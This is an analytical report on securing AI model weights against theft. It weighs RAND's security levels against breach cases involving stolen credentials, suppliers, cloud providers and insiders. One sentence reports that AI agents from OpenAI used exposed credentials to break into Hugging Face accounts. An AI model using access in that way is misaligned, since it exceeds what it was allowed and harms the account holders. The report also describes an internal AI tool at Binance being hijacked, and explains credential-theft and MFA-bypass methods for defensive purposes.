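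Flaws in products that many organizations use are a realistic concern. According to SecurityWeek, 25 of the 90 zero-days that Google counted in 2025 were in Microsoft products. Google counted another 21 in security and networking products, so a device that a company buys for extra protection may itself give an attacker a way in.

RAND's definition of an independent layer is meant to address this. The security team must believe that each layer would hold even if all the others failed, and reviewers must test each layer separately. But separate tests can't reveal a shared flaw that nobody on the defender's side knows about.

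Defences offer more protection when they don't all depend on software. At SL4, for example, RAND suggests using low-capacity cables to limit outgoing data. An attacker with 50 zero-days might take over every computer connected to one, but none of those flaws would increase the cable's capacity.

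## Breach reports on stolen credentials, misconfiguration and stray copies

An attacker who can log in as an employee may not need a software flaw. Seven of the 38 attack vectors work this way or similarly. Four involve credentials, meaning anything a system accepts as proof of identity, such as a password, a key or a browser cookie. The other three bypass the main defences. There are far more public cases of these routes than of state stockpiles of zero-days.

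### From one login to the weights

Many of these attacks begin with an ordinary employee's password, which the attacker phishes, guesses or finds in public. RAND cites figures that 6% of all passwords are among the 1,000 most common, and that 5.5 of every 1,000 code changes on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, contain an unprotected password, key or similar secret. Many of those secrets would open nothing important. Attackers also exploit reused passwords. In 2012, hackers got into Dropbox with an employee's password that had leaked from LinkedIn.

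The password alone shouldn't be enough, because even SL1 requires a second proof of identity, usually a code from a text message or an app. But attackers can get past these codes:

- A fake login page can pass the password and the code to the real site before the code expires.
- In SIM swapping, the attacker gets the victim's phone number moved to another phone, which then receives the codes. One criminal ring used this method to steal $400 million in cryptocurrency from 50 Americans.
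- The attacker can persuade a help desk to reset the login. The National CIO Review's *Speed Access Reuse and Limited Visibility Define Recent Cyberattacks* lists this among the methods that Google's investigators saw in 2025.

According to RAND, a phishing service that could defeat multifactor authentication reportedly cost $400 a month, which is within an amateur attacker's $1,000 budget.

After a successful login, the site gives the browser a session token, a string of characters that stands in for the login until it expires. Anyone who copies the token can use the account without the password or the phone. Programs called infostealers collect these tokens and saved passwords from infected computers. The SolarWinds hackers forged their own login tokens for Microsoft's cloud.

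The first account usually doesn't give access to anything very sensitive, so the attacker uses it to reach one that does. In an attack on the Sands Hotel, intruders entered through a poorly protected test server, then used a tool called mimikatz to extract a senior systems engineer's credentials. At LastPass, which makes a password manager, attackers exploited software on an employee's personal computer, recorded the employee's keystrokes and used the captured password to open sensitive company material.

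At an AI developer, the last account in the chain may belong to software rather than a person. The servers that run a model have to load its weights, so the software on them needs its own account, called a machine account or service account, with permission to read the file. An attacker who steals that account's key, or gets permission to start new programs under the account, can read the weights too.

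### What a hardware key stops

RAND requires hardware security keys at SL2 and above for direct access to the weights and to any code that can reach them. A hardware key is a small device that answers a cryptographic challenge from the site at login. The answer is tied to the site's address, so an answer given to a fake page is useless on the real one. This stops the most common way of defeating multifactor login, but an attacker has other options.

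| Attacker's step | Effect of a hardware key |
|---|---|
| Phishing a password and a code | Stops it |
| Persuading the help desk to register a new key | None, unless account recovery is as strict as login |
| Copying a session token after login | None until the site asks for the key again |
| Running malware on the employee's computer | Little, since the employee has already logged in |
| Stealing a machine account's key | None, since no person is there to touch the device |

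SL2 makes a stolen token less useful by requiring the hardware key for every sensitive interaction, or for any that comes more than a short period (such as 60 seconds) after the last check. This should work well against a token copied to another computer, but less well against malware on the employee's own machine, which can wait for the employee to touch the key and then act within that period.

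RAND is particularly concerned about the emergency access that some legal and system administration staff hold, often through "break glass" accounts. It says these accounts often open material that is hard to reach any other way, and that some of the departments that hold them know little about technology. An emergency account may also have to work when the normal login system is down, and then it can't rely on that system's checks. RAND bases its concern on conversations with experts and cites no breach through such an account, so it is hard to say how often attackers use them.

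### Misconfigured storage, stray copies and side entrances

Attackers don't always need stolen credentials. According to figures cited by RAND, organisations unintentionally disclosed their own information in more than 11% of over 20,000 publicly reported American data breaches. In 2017, criminals broke into nearly 23,000 MongoDB databases and held them to ransom. A common configuration error had left the databases open without a password.

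In the most relevant case for model weights, Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data in 2023, including passwords, keys, more than 30,000 internal messages and backups of employees' workstations. Someone had issued an access token for Microsoft's cloud storage that gave access to more than intended. The exposed data was about 38 times the size of the file that Anthropic's security chief described the same year. The case shows that a company with a large security team can expose that much data by mistake, although it doesn't prove that anyone downloaded the data.

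Weights can also leak through stray copies. Training software regularly saves checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights, so that a crash doesn't waste the whole run. A late checkpoint may be almost as good as the finished model. Developers also make backups, and researchers make temporary copies that they forget to delete. Each extra copy, like each extra employee with access, makes a leak more likely. SL2 therefore requires either a mechanism that prevents unauthorized copies or regular searches for them.

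RAND's examples of this route all involve other kinds of data, not models. Attackers took user data from Uber's database backups, which the company kept in a less secure environment than its main systems. A thief stole a laptop holding personal records on 17.5 million people from an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The Uber case is the closer parallel, because a large model wouldn't fit on a typical laptop.

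The third way around is a neglected login route, such as password recovery or an old protocol that doesn't require a second factor. Attackers got into the software company Citrix by trying common passwords on an old email interface. Kubernetes manages programs across many servers, and hundreds of organisations, including Tesla, left its control panels open to the internet without a password.

RAND's panel scored this route 1 for both amateurs and opportunistic professionals, which looks low. RAND says finding such a weakness takes time but using it should then be "fairly easy". A professional with several weeks (OC2) has time to look. The score also depends on how likely the victim is to have the weakness, which may explain the low rating. Raising OC2's score to 2 would move the defences from SL3 to SL2.

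### Lapsus$ and the breaches at AI companies

Lapsus$, a loosely organised group that included teenagers, used targeted phishing, SIM swapping and similar tricks to gain access to sensitive information at Microsoft, Nvidia, Okta, Samsung and many other companies. In March 2022, Microsoft confirmed that the group had stolen source code. RAND also cites Lapsus$ as proof that attackers can overcome at least some forms of multifactor login.

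These cases support the panel's score of 4 for social engineering by OC2 attackers. Lapsus$ had no known state backing, yet it succeeded against companies that were probably better defended than the SL1 company the experts had in mind. The cases don't show how many companies the group tried and failed to enter, so they can't confirm a success rate of 60–80%.

Recent breaches at AI companies involve similar methods, and one reached development machines. Fireworks sells AI infrastructure to more than 10,000 customers. Greig reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026) that a financially motivated criminal group stole billing information and "secrets", the credentials people and programs use to access systems. Fireworks discovered that breach on October 6. On October 23, criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted the company's research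 machines. The next day they reached those machines through the provider, ran their own program, and gained access to datasets and "other AI-related data".

Running a program on a developer's research machines is close to what someone stealing weights would want to do. But "other AI-related data" could mean anything from test results to a complete model, so the case doesn't show that the criminals reached any weights.

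Other attackers only want to use a model. In November 2026, the software companies WorkOS, Northflank and Trigger.dev disclosed hacks. Arghire (2026) reported in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* that hackers had been stealing AI access tokens for "LLM-jacking", which means running a language model on someone else's account. A stolen token lets the thief send the model questions, but the weights stay on the developer's servers and the developer can cancel the token. These thefts are evidence that criminals look for AI credentials, but they shouldn't count as near-thefts of weights.

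Exposed credentials also played a part in the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The News International's *New details show how far the OpenAI hack went* (2026) reports that the intruders, AI agents from OpenAI, used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four services.

### The Binance theft

The best-documented recent case comes from outside AI. In October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). North Korea denies it.

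Binance published its own account on November 3. Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, gives most of the steps below:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June | Engineer A, who worked on the systems that hold customers' funds, clicked on a malicious search advertisement and installed a tampered copy of a common programming tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the attackers had learned what the engineer and some colleagues did. |
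| September | Someone posing as a project director contacted Engineer B on a genuine job site. Near the end of a second sham interview, B downloaded an "assignment" onto a work computer. It contained malicious code that the computer's security software missed. |
| October 20 | From B's computer, the attackers used one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the computers of Engineer A and a third engineer, C. On A's machine they found a token that let its holder start new programs on Binance's servers. |
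| October 29 | The attackers logged in to C's computer, used A's credentials to start a program and triggered the theft. Five wallets sent out 233 million units of one cryptocurrency in four minutes. |

A hardware key would probably not have stopped the September attack, because B ran the malicious code on a computer that already had access. Changing A's credentials in June was sensible, but the attackers still knew whom to target. Keeping the funds on servers rather than laptops didn't protect them, because a laptop held a token that could start programs on those servers. An AI developer that keeps its weights only on servers, as SL2 requires, could have the same weakness.

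The security executive Ori Segal, interviewed in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, considered the hijacked AI tool the only new element of the hack, but even that has a precedent. In 2022, an attacker who had tricked an Uber employee used the company's own security software to run code on more machines, according to RAND. In both cases, the attacker took over a tool that could already reach many computers. It probably makes sense to guard any such tool as carefully as the most sensitive machine it can control.

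The case also illustrates RAND's warning about repeated attempts. Binance said it had detected and prevented 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026. If the October theft was the only success, Binance stopped 57 of 58 attacks, or just over 98%, and still suffered the theft, though the 57 were surely not all operations of this size.

Stealing weights would differ from the Binance theft in two ways. The size of the file would slow the thief down, giving a developer more time to react than Binance had. But nobody could freeze a copied model, whereas Binance and its partners froze about $2.85 billion of the stolen funds, according to The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026).

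### How often attackers use stolen credentials

The 2026 edition of the annual data breach study by Verizon, an American telecoms company, covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches. Security Point Break (2026) reports that attackers first got in by exploiting software flaws in 31% of cases, up from 20% a year earlier, and by abusing credentials in 13%. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that the data run from November 2024 to October 2025, and that this was the first time in the study's 19 years that credential abuse was not the most common way in.

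Stolen credentials are still common in breaches despite this fall. Verizon noted that part of the fall came from a change in how it classifies cases. The 13% also covers only breaches that began with credential abuse. Attackers abused credentials at some point in 39% of breaches, according to CIS's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR*. The later steps of a breach matter at least as much as the first to someone trying to reach weights.

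The first step also varies with the kind of system. Mandiant, Google's breach investigation business, publishes figures from the cases it worked on in 2025. The table combines these with Mandiant's cloud figures, reported by SecurityWeek, and its email phishing figure, reported by The National CIO Review.

| First way in | All intrusions | Cloud-related intrusions |
|---|---|---|
| Software exploits | 32% | 6% |
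| Voice phishing (tricking people by phone) | 11% | 23% |
| Email phishing | 6% | 15% |

Stolen credentials accounted for another 16% of the cloud cases, so together with phishing they made up 54%, nine times the share of exploits. The cloud figures are probably more relevant to developers that keep their weights with a cloud provider.

SpyCloud, a company that documents stolen credentials, highlights Verizon's widely repeated finding that 73% of ransomware victims had an infostealer infection or a credential leak in the year before the attack. To show that leaks lead to ransomware, we would also need the same figure for similar organisations that escaped it. Leaks may also be common among those organisations. The same data show a median of seven credential leaks a year for small organisations and 20 for larger ones. If those medians cover all the organisations studied, at least half of them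 would have had a leak in any given year, whether or not anyone attacked them.

### Thefts that nobody notices

All these figures cover only discovered intrusions. Ransomware gangs announce themselves because they want to be paid, and Binance could see that its money was gone. A thief who copies a model leaves the original in place, so the owner has no missing file to notice.

If state intrusions become public less often than criminal ones, public records can badly understate the share carried out by states. Suppose criminals carry out 80 intrusions and states carry out 20. If half of the criminal intrusions and one in 20 of the state intrusions become public, the record would contain 40 criminal cases and one state case. States would appear responsible for about 2% of intrusions when their true share was 20%.

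Intruders also often have plenty of time. Google Cloud reports that the median intruder in 2025 went undetected for 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both in espionage cases and in cases where North Koreans had got themselves hired as IT workers. In 122 days, an intruder sending data at 100 megabits per second could send out a terabyte more than 130 times, unless the developer limits outgoing data. These medians leave out intrusions that were never discovered, so the true figures are probably higher.

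A company that discovers an intruder may still be unable to tell how close the intruder came to the weights. Binance first blamed a single compromised laptop and later found other points of entry. Greig reports that, according to its chief executive, the attackers used a self-destruct mechanism to erase their tools and traces. As a partial remedy, RAND's SL2 benchmark includes recording every sensitive interaction in a log that nobody can edit afterwards. The log would help investigators only if the intruder used a system it covers, and it might not cover a forgotten backup.

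## Breach reports on suppliers and cloud providers

An attacker who can't get into an AI developer's own systems may be able to get into one of its suppliers. RAND's 2024 inventory has three vectors for attacks on suppliers. Two more cover deliberate weaknesses in shared security technology and the theft of secrets that protect many companies at once. The inventory has no separate vector for cloud providers, although they are the most important suppliers for many developers because their machines hold the weights.

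### Three ways in through a supplier

The first supply chain vector, "services and equipment", covers products a company uses. The second covers outside code that programmers build into the company's own software. According to RAND, such code often makes up most of an organisation's codebase. The third covers vendors that hold the company's data or can log in to its systems.

In the breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, hackers based in China stole a subcontractor's login credential, used it to enter the agency's systems and accessed tens of millions of background-check records.

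The weak point can also be a supplier's supplier. Okta sells login services to other companies. In 2022, the Lapsus$ group broke into Okta through one of its vendors, and RAND says this gave the group access to 366 companies. A customer could have reviewed Okta's security carefully without hearing of that vendor.

RAND defines supply chain attacks as intentional, but several of its examples are accidental flaws. One is Log4Shell, a programming error that was in a common Java logging tool for close to a decade. Another is a set of weaknesses in the firmware (the low-level software built into hardware) of millions of servers, discovered through a breach of the hardware maker Gigabyte. Attackers can exploit such flaws without corrupting a supplier, so the evidence for deliberate attacks on suppliers is somewhat weaker than the list of examples suggests.

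### Corrupted software

The best-known deliberate case is SolarWinds, discovered in 2020. Hackers compromised SolarWinds' network management software and used it to reach Microsoft, Intel, Cisco and many US government departments, including the Pentagon and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA. RAND points out that many AI developers buy essential hardware and software from those three companies.

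On March 29, 2024, Andres Freund warned a security mailing list about a backdoor in xz, a free-software compression library. The backdoor could compromise servers through SSH, the standard tool for remote login. The malicious code was "upstream", meaning in the original project, so even exact copies of the project's release contained the backdoor.

At SL4, RAND requires all software to meet Level 3 of SLSA, a commonly used specification for proving where a program came from and how it was built. This gives limited protection, because SLSA doesn't cover a program's dependencies, the other packages it needs to run. It also doesn't rule out malicious code that the supplier added on purpose, so a program with a backdoor can still have an accurate record of origin.

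Records of where components came from still help trace who received a bad one. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025), an industry paper, lists these records among its key measures and extends supply chain security beyond code to data, infrastructure, models and applications.

Attackers also use package registries, the public sites from which programmers download ready-made code. In 2018, someone added malicious code to a widely used package on npm, the JavaScript registry. Users downloaded the package 8 million times in the nearly two months before anyone noticed. The code searched for Bitcoin and wallet keys, so most of those downloads probably did no damage. In 2024, PyPI, the Python registry, briefly stopped accepting new accounts and projects after attackers flooded it with malicious packages whose names resembled those of legitimate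 packages.

These thieves mostly wanted cryptocurrency, but code that can search a computer for wallet keys can also search it for credentials that give access to model weights. The 2026 Binance theft, which began with a tampered programming tool, shows how useful access to a computer can be to thieves.

The number of packages matters because a program usually gives outside code the same permissions as its own. Suppose a developer's software uses 1,000 outside packages, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of being corrupted in a given year. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one goes bad is

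P = 1 − 0.9999^1000

or about 9.5%. If the server that loads the weights needs only 50 of those packages, the risk there falls to about 0.5%. This is a good argument for the SL3 rule that code with access to the weights should use as little outside code as possible.

RAND's measures at the lower levels look weak against these cases. At SL1, the developer must check that important software has a good reputation, which xz and the npm package presumably had. SL2 adds a review of every new vendor and supplier, but a free project run by volunteers has no vendor to review. At SL4, only applications that have passed a thorough security review may run on devices with access, unless there is an important business need. RAND expects popular machine-learning platforms to fail such a review because they have so many dependencies.

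### Deliberate backdoors and stolen master keys

A backdoor is a flaw that someone deliberately puts into a security product or standard. The clearest example comes from Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines. In Operation Rubicon, the CIA and German intelligence secretly owned the company and weakened its devices' encryption, which let them read classified information from dozens of countries for several decades.

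A case like Crypto AG would be hard to catch with ordinary supplier checks. At SL3, RAND tells developers to buy hardware from reputable, independent companies that have not been accused of espionage, but Crypto AG's customers presumably believed they were doing that.

Another example is the TETRA radio standard, which police forces use around the world. Its export version had a backdoor that cut the encryption key to 32 bits. That leaves about 4.3 billion possible keys, and a computer testing a million a second would try them all in 72 minutes. The backdoor dated from 1995 and became public only in 2023.

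RAND gives eight examples of deliberate backdoors, but states only these two as fact. The other six are allegations, suspicions or theoretical possibilities, such as the claim that the NSA weakened a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. The lack of proof is unsurprising, since a good backdoor looks like an honest mistake, but it makes it very hard to judge how often backdoors are planted. The experts' score of 2 for the two strongest classes of attacker seems reasonable. RAND thinks that only a few states and a somewhat larger number of big technology companies have enough influence over standards or infrastructure to plant a backdoor in widely used technology.

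A thief who can break a weakened cipher still has to get hold of the encrypted weights, perhaps by tapping a cable between two data centres.

The related vector, "secret material that undermines a protocol", covers the theft of a key on which many organisations depend. In 2011, an attacker broke into DigiNotar, a company that issued the certificates browsers use to recognise genuine websites, and issued false ones that exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranians. Google and its users could not have protected the stolen secret because it did not belong to them.

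### What a cloud provider controls

A developer that rents machines controls its own accounts and programs, but the provider controls most of the underlying systems. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an investigation by a panel of US officials and private experts, warns that an attacker who compromises a provider can quickly move on to its customers' data or networks. The table lists the main ways an attacker could reach model weights through a provider.

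| What the provider controls | How a compromise could reach the weights | Closest vectors in the inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervisor, the software that divides a physical machine among customers | The attacker reads a customer's memory while the model runs | Services and equipment; individual zero-days |
| Identity service, which decides who may log in | The attacker makes a login that the provider's other services accept as genuine | Services and equipment; secret material that undermines a protocol |
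| Key management service | The attacker uses the customer's key to decrypt stored weights | Services and equipment; vendors with access to information |
| Staff | An employee with administrative or physical access copies data or lets someone in | Bribes and cooperation; extortion; direct physical access |
| Firmware | Hidden code runs beneath the customer's operating system, where the customer's security software may not see it | Services and equipment |

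Encrypting the stored weights helps much less against someone who controls the hypervisor than against someone who steals a disk, because an ordinary server has to decrypt the weights to run the model. Confidential computing, an SL4 measure, is meant to protect the decrypted weights from that attacker by keeping them inside a sealed part of the chip.

Public evidence is stronger for some of the five rows than for others. The identity service has the best-documented case, the theft of a Microsoft signing key. For weaknesses in the cloud platform, RAND cites ChaosDB, a flaw in Microsoft's Azure that allowed remote takeover of customers' accounts, but names no victim. The entry on server firmware also describes weaknesses but names no cloud customer who lost data through them. RAND gives no example of a thief reading a customer's memory through a hypervisor, or of a cloud employee selling access.

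The closest case at an AI company is the Fireworks breach of October 2026, in which criminals reached research machines through a cloud provider.

### The stolen Microsoft signing key

When someone logs in to a cloud service, the identity service issues a token and signs it with a secret cryptographic key. Other services check the signature before letting the user in. Anyone who steals the signing key can make valid tokens for other people's accounts, without a password or the hardware keys that RAND requires at SL2.

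In May 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used such a key to read email on Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. The Cyber Safety Review Board considers the group affiliated with China. The intruders got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. They had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

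Two separate failures made this possible. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. It replaced such keys by hand, and stopped replacing them in 2021 after the process led to a major outage. It had no automatic alerts to warn staff about the keys' age, so this one still worked 27 months after its planned retirement.

The key should also have worked only for consumer accounts. Microsoft had begun publishing its consumer and business keys in one list, but it hadn't properly updated the software that checked tokens to tell the two kinds of key apart. Exchange Online therefore accepted a consumer signature on a token for a government mailbox. The key and the flaw gave the group access to essentially any Exchange Online account in the world.

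The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. Its security team noticed odd activity in the department's mail systems on June 15, and the next day an alert the team had written pointed to the intrusion. The alert relied on a detailed log of mailbox access that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a premium licence. The Commerce Department, another victim, had no such licence, and Microsoft couldn't give it the older records because Microsoft had never collected them.

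Nobody has publicly explained how the group got the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, including a secret quantum computer and an insider who took the key when it was made. In September 2023, it announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved after a failure. It soon realised it hadn't found a crash dump containing the key, but didn't correct the statement until March 2024.

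Microsoft also suspects a link to a 2021 intrusion, in which the same group entered its corporate network through an engineer whose company Microsoft had bought the year before. The group had probably compromised the engineer's device before the purchase, and Microsoft then gave the engineer a corporate login. There is no direct evidence that the key was taken then.

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It based this partly on a comparison with other large providers:

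- Google keeps a record of most of the tokens it issues, so it can recognise one that it didn't issue.
- Amazon signs each request in a way that authorises only that action.
- Oracle gives each customer a separate pair of keys.

The Board's account of events is strong evidence, since Microsoft cooperated fully and investigators spoke to 20 organisations. Its comparison of Microsoft with other providers is weaker, because it relies largely on what those providers told the Board about their own systems, and no comparable breach had tested them.

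The case shows that a customer can follow every rule for its own logins and still be exposed by a key it has never seen. It doesn't prove that the group could have stolen model weights. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the key could have given access to other Microsoft cloud applications that trusted its signature, but the Board doesn't say whether these included the storage or computing services where a developer would keep a model. The emails were also tiny compared with a terabyte of weights, so any limit on outgoing data would still have applied to a theft of weights.

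### Why the inventory has no vector for the cloud

RAND lists most of its cloud cases, including ChaosDB, Okta and Storm-0558, under "services and equipment", along with printers and the wiring in the walls. It doesn't explain why the cloud has no entry of its own. The most likely reason is that the report concentrates on measures AI companies can take themselves, and a customer can't repair its provider's identity service.

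The category an incident is filed under affects the security level (SL) at which defences against it start. Under RAND's rule, defences against compromised services and equipment start at SL2, and defences against stolen secret material start at SL3. Storm-0558 would fit at least as well in the second category as in the first. Crypto AG appears under both compromised services and equipment (SL2) and deliberate backdoors (SL4).

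Nobody asked the experts how likely an attacker is to compromise a major cloud provider. They gave services and equipment a 5 for OC4 attackers, which means a better than 80% chance of success. That may be plausible for compromising at least one of the hundreds of products a company uses, but it isn't an estimate of the chance of breaking into Google's or Amazon's cloud.

### Who has to meet the security level

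The benchmarks say more about cloud providers than the list of vectors does.

| Level | What the benchmark asks |
|---|---|
| SL1 | The developer keeps the weights mainly with standard cloud providers |
| SL2 | Standard cloud data centres still meet the rule on guards; the security team reviews every new supplier |
| SL3 | The cloud network handles only sensitive data, as Amazon's GovCloud does; other customers don't share the machines; suppliers with possible access to sensitive material are as secure as the developer |
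| SL4 | The developer's hardware has at least a separate room; the weights stay encrypted outside a sealed part of the chip |
| SL5 | Hardware and software come from the developer or from an extremely reliable source |

From SL3 upwards, a security level covers the cloud provider as well as the developer. If a developer runs the same model on three clouds, its security level can be no higher than that of the least secure cloud. Any partner that lawfully holds a copy of the weights limits the level in the same way.

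The SL3 benchmark is unclear about what counts as third-party access to weights. It allows the developer to store them in a suitable cloud, but also says that no third-party service may have access to them. A provider that runs the hypervisor could technically read whatever its customers' machines are processing. The rule probably refers to access that the developer grants, because a literal reading would exclude most cloud services until confidential computing is introduced at SL4. RAND suspects that standard cloud services can't meet the SL4 storage rules anyway, though a more specialised service might.

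Checking a provider's security is also difficult. SL3 requires the developer to validate it, but the Cyber Safety Review Board found that providers don't always disclose flaws in their own systems if customers have nothing to fix. Even the US government, a very large customer, didn't know that a seven-year-old key could open its email. The Board recommended that CISA check each year which protections the major providers use and publish the results. A developer could use that list when choosing a cloud, although it wouldn't show how well the protections work.

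Developers that may need the highest security levels should start early. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, in their work on protecting research know-how, list supply chain verification among the measures that organisations should plan for now, even if they won't complete them for years.

### Are large providers safer?

A large provider is probably safer for most companies than their own server room, because it has guards, specialists and modern login systems that a small developer could hardly match. RAND advises companies at the lower levels to rely on established products, because home-made security is more likely to add flaws than remove them. A provider can also protect many customers at once, as Microsoft did when it shut Storm-0558 out of every victim's mailbox by cancelling one key. Only Microsoft could identify most of the victims.

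The counterargument is that a provider's failure can affect all its customers at once, which makes the provider a much more attractive target. Researchers have followed the hacking group Storm-0558 for more than 20 years. Industry investigators link it to the 2009 attacks on Google and many other companies, and to the 2011 theft of secrets from RSA, whose login devices had tens of millions of users. A group like this may spend far more effort on a shared provider than on any one customer.

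Suppose ten developers run their own machines, and each has an independent 10% chance of losing its weights in a year. The chance that at least one developer loses its weights is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Now suppose they all move to one provider with a 2% chance of a breach that exposes everyone, and that their other risks disappear.

| | Separate machines | One shared provider |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to each developer | 10% | 2% |
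| Chance that at least one loses its weights | 65% | 2% |
| Average number of developers affected | 1 | 0.2 |
| Chance that all ten lose their weights together | One in 10 billion | One in 50 |

The shared provider is better on every measure except the last, and how much that one matters depends on the threat. If the main danger is the theft of any highly capable model, one theft may be nearly as bad as ten, and the provider is clearly the better choice. A government worried about a rival obtaining all its country's leading models at once would care much more about the last measure.

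Moving to the cloud doesn't remove a developer's other risks, because its staff still have laptops and logins. If half of the original 10% risk remained, each developer's total would be 1 − (0.95 × 0.98), or about 7%. That is still an improvement, but if the provider's chance of such a breach were 6% instead of 2%, the total would be about 11%, slightly worse than before the move.

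## Case records on insiders, partners and legal compulsion

Some people can obtain model weights without breaking into an AI developer, because they work there, hold a copy under contract, or can legally compel access. RAND's inventory lists five vectors of this kind. Three target individuals: bribes and cooperation, extortion, and candidate placement (getting an agent hired). The other two, organizational leverage and organizationally approved access, target the company as a whole. Court records contain a fair amount about the vectors that target individuals but very little about the other two.

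### How a recruiter hides who is asking

RAND points out that a foreign spy can pretend to be anyone when recruiting an employee, and so doesn't have to persuade a loyal employee to betray the company. Many approaches begin at a conference or online, with an attractive business or academic offer from someone using a false identity.

The recruiter can also fit the story to the target's beliefs. They might pose as a transparency campaigner when approaching an employee who wants the company to be more open, or tell an employee who thinks AI is moving too fast about a scheme to slow it down. Some targets may never realise they have done anything wrong, because they think someone is paying them to try out a new product.

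The disguise makes loyalty a weaker defence, since the employee doesn't believe they are helping an enemy. It also protects the recruiter, because an employee who reports the approach would be reporting a person who doesn't exist.

RAND gives no figures for how often this works, and its examples are better evidence that recruiters exploit people's beliefs than that they disguise who they are. Ana Montes spied for Cuba inside US intelligence for well over a decade because she opposed American policy in Central America, but she knew she was helping Cuba. The 2026 Binance theft is a better example of disguise, because the engineer who ran the malicious code thought it was part of a job interview.

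SL3 includes training to help staff recognise an approach, which is hard to do if the approach looks like something else. Limits on what one employee can do alone should work better, because they don't depend on anyone recognising the recruiter. Suppose n employees can copy the weights, and each has an independent chance q of giving in. If two people must approve every copy, the thief needs at least two of them, and the chance of that is

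P = 1 − (1 − q)^n − nq(1 − q)^(n−1)

| Employees with access (q = 2%) | At least one gives in | At least two give in |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64% | 26% |
| 10 | 18% | 1.6% |

The approval rule helps much more when few people have access. The true risk could be lower than the figures in the last column, because the two employees would have to work for the same thief. It could also be higher, because a story that appeals to one member of a team may appeal to the rest.

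### Threats, and leverage made to order

Recruiters can extort employees who have no guilty secret. RAND describes recruiters who ask for a small favour, such as copying one file, and then threaten to expose the employee for doing it. Even minor criminals can find out where someone lives, and states can go further and threaten relatives. Russia, for example, has been accused of forcing Ukrainian intelligence officers to spy by threatening to kill their families.

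These examples are accusations and press reports rather than convictions, which is unsurprising because a victim who gives in has good reason to keep quiet. A company can't protect an engineer's parents in another country, but it can ensure that the engineer won't lose their job for reporting a threat.

### The Google engineer

The most detailed court record about an AI company concerns Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google from 2019 to 2023. Prosecutors said he stole more than 100 documents about the company's AI supercomputers and data centres. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*, he founded an AI startup in China while still employed and told investors that he was one of ten people in the world who could replicate Google's systems.

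According to the 2024 indictment, he pasted material from Google's files into a notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. The uploads began in May 2022, and Google questioned him about them only in December 2023.

Prosecutors charged Ding with four counts of trade secret theft in 2024. In February 2025, a new indictment raised the theft counts to seven and added seven counts of economic espionage. A jury took three hours to convict him on all 14, according to *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). In August 2026, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions but not the theft convictions, which each carried up to ten years in prison. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that the judge sentenced him to one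 year minus a day in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine.

To prove the espionage charge, prosecutors had to show that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Chhabria had ruled earlier, according to Courthouse News, that they didn't have to show that a government sponsored or coordinated it. The charge still failed. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports that the judge found no sign at trial that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties, or that Ding meant to give the secrets to anyone in the government.

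The Ding case doesn't fit the inventory well. RAND describes human intelligence as influencing people, so the insider is always acting under someone else's influence, but Ding seems to have been working for his own company. The defences against both kinds of insider are largely the same, but a developer that screens only for contact with foreign agents could miss an employee who wants to start a business.

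The documents were also far smaller than a set of weights, and pasting into a notes app would not work for a terabyte of data. The case is good evidence that an insider can keep taking technical plans from a well-defended company for more than a year, but weak evidence that the same person could have taken a model.

Commercial rivals can benefit from insiders too. In a lawsuit reported by Fortune (2026), Apple alleges that an iPhone engineer who left for OpenAI kept a company laptop and continued to receive internal information from a contact at Apple. OpenAI denies the allegations and, according to The Peak, says the suit is meant to slow its product development and deter people from joining the company.

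### Agents who apply for jobs

Getting an agent hired takes longer than bribing an existing employee, but the agent may gain lasting access. RAND notes that an intelligence service doesn't have to train someone for one particular company, because many employers look for similar qualifications. A state could therefore send an agent it trained years ago to an AI developer that didn't exist at the time.

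RAND's historical examples vary in quality. Kim Philby, whom RAND places in MI5 although he worked mainly for MI6, is a true case of placement because Soviet intelligence recruited him before he joined. Hanjuan Jin, a Motorola engineer, is not an obvious case because the outcome of her trial does not show that anyone had placed her at the company. In 2007, officers stopped her at a Chicago airport with more than 1,000 company documents and a one-way ticket to China. In 2012, a judge convicted her of trade secret theft, acquitted her of economic espionage and sentenced her to four years.

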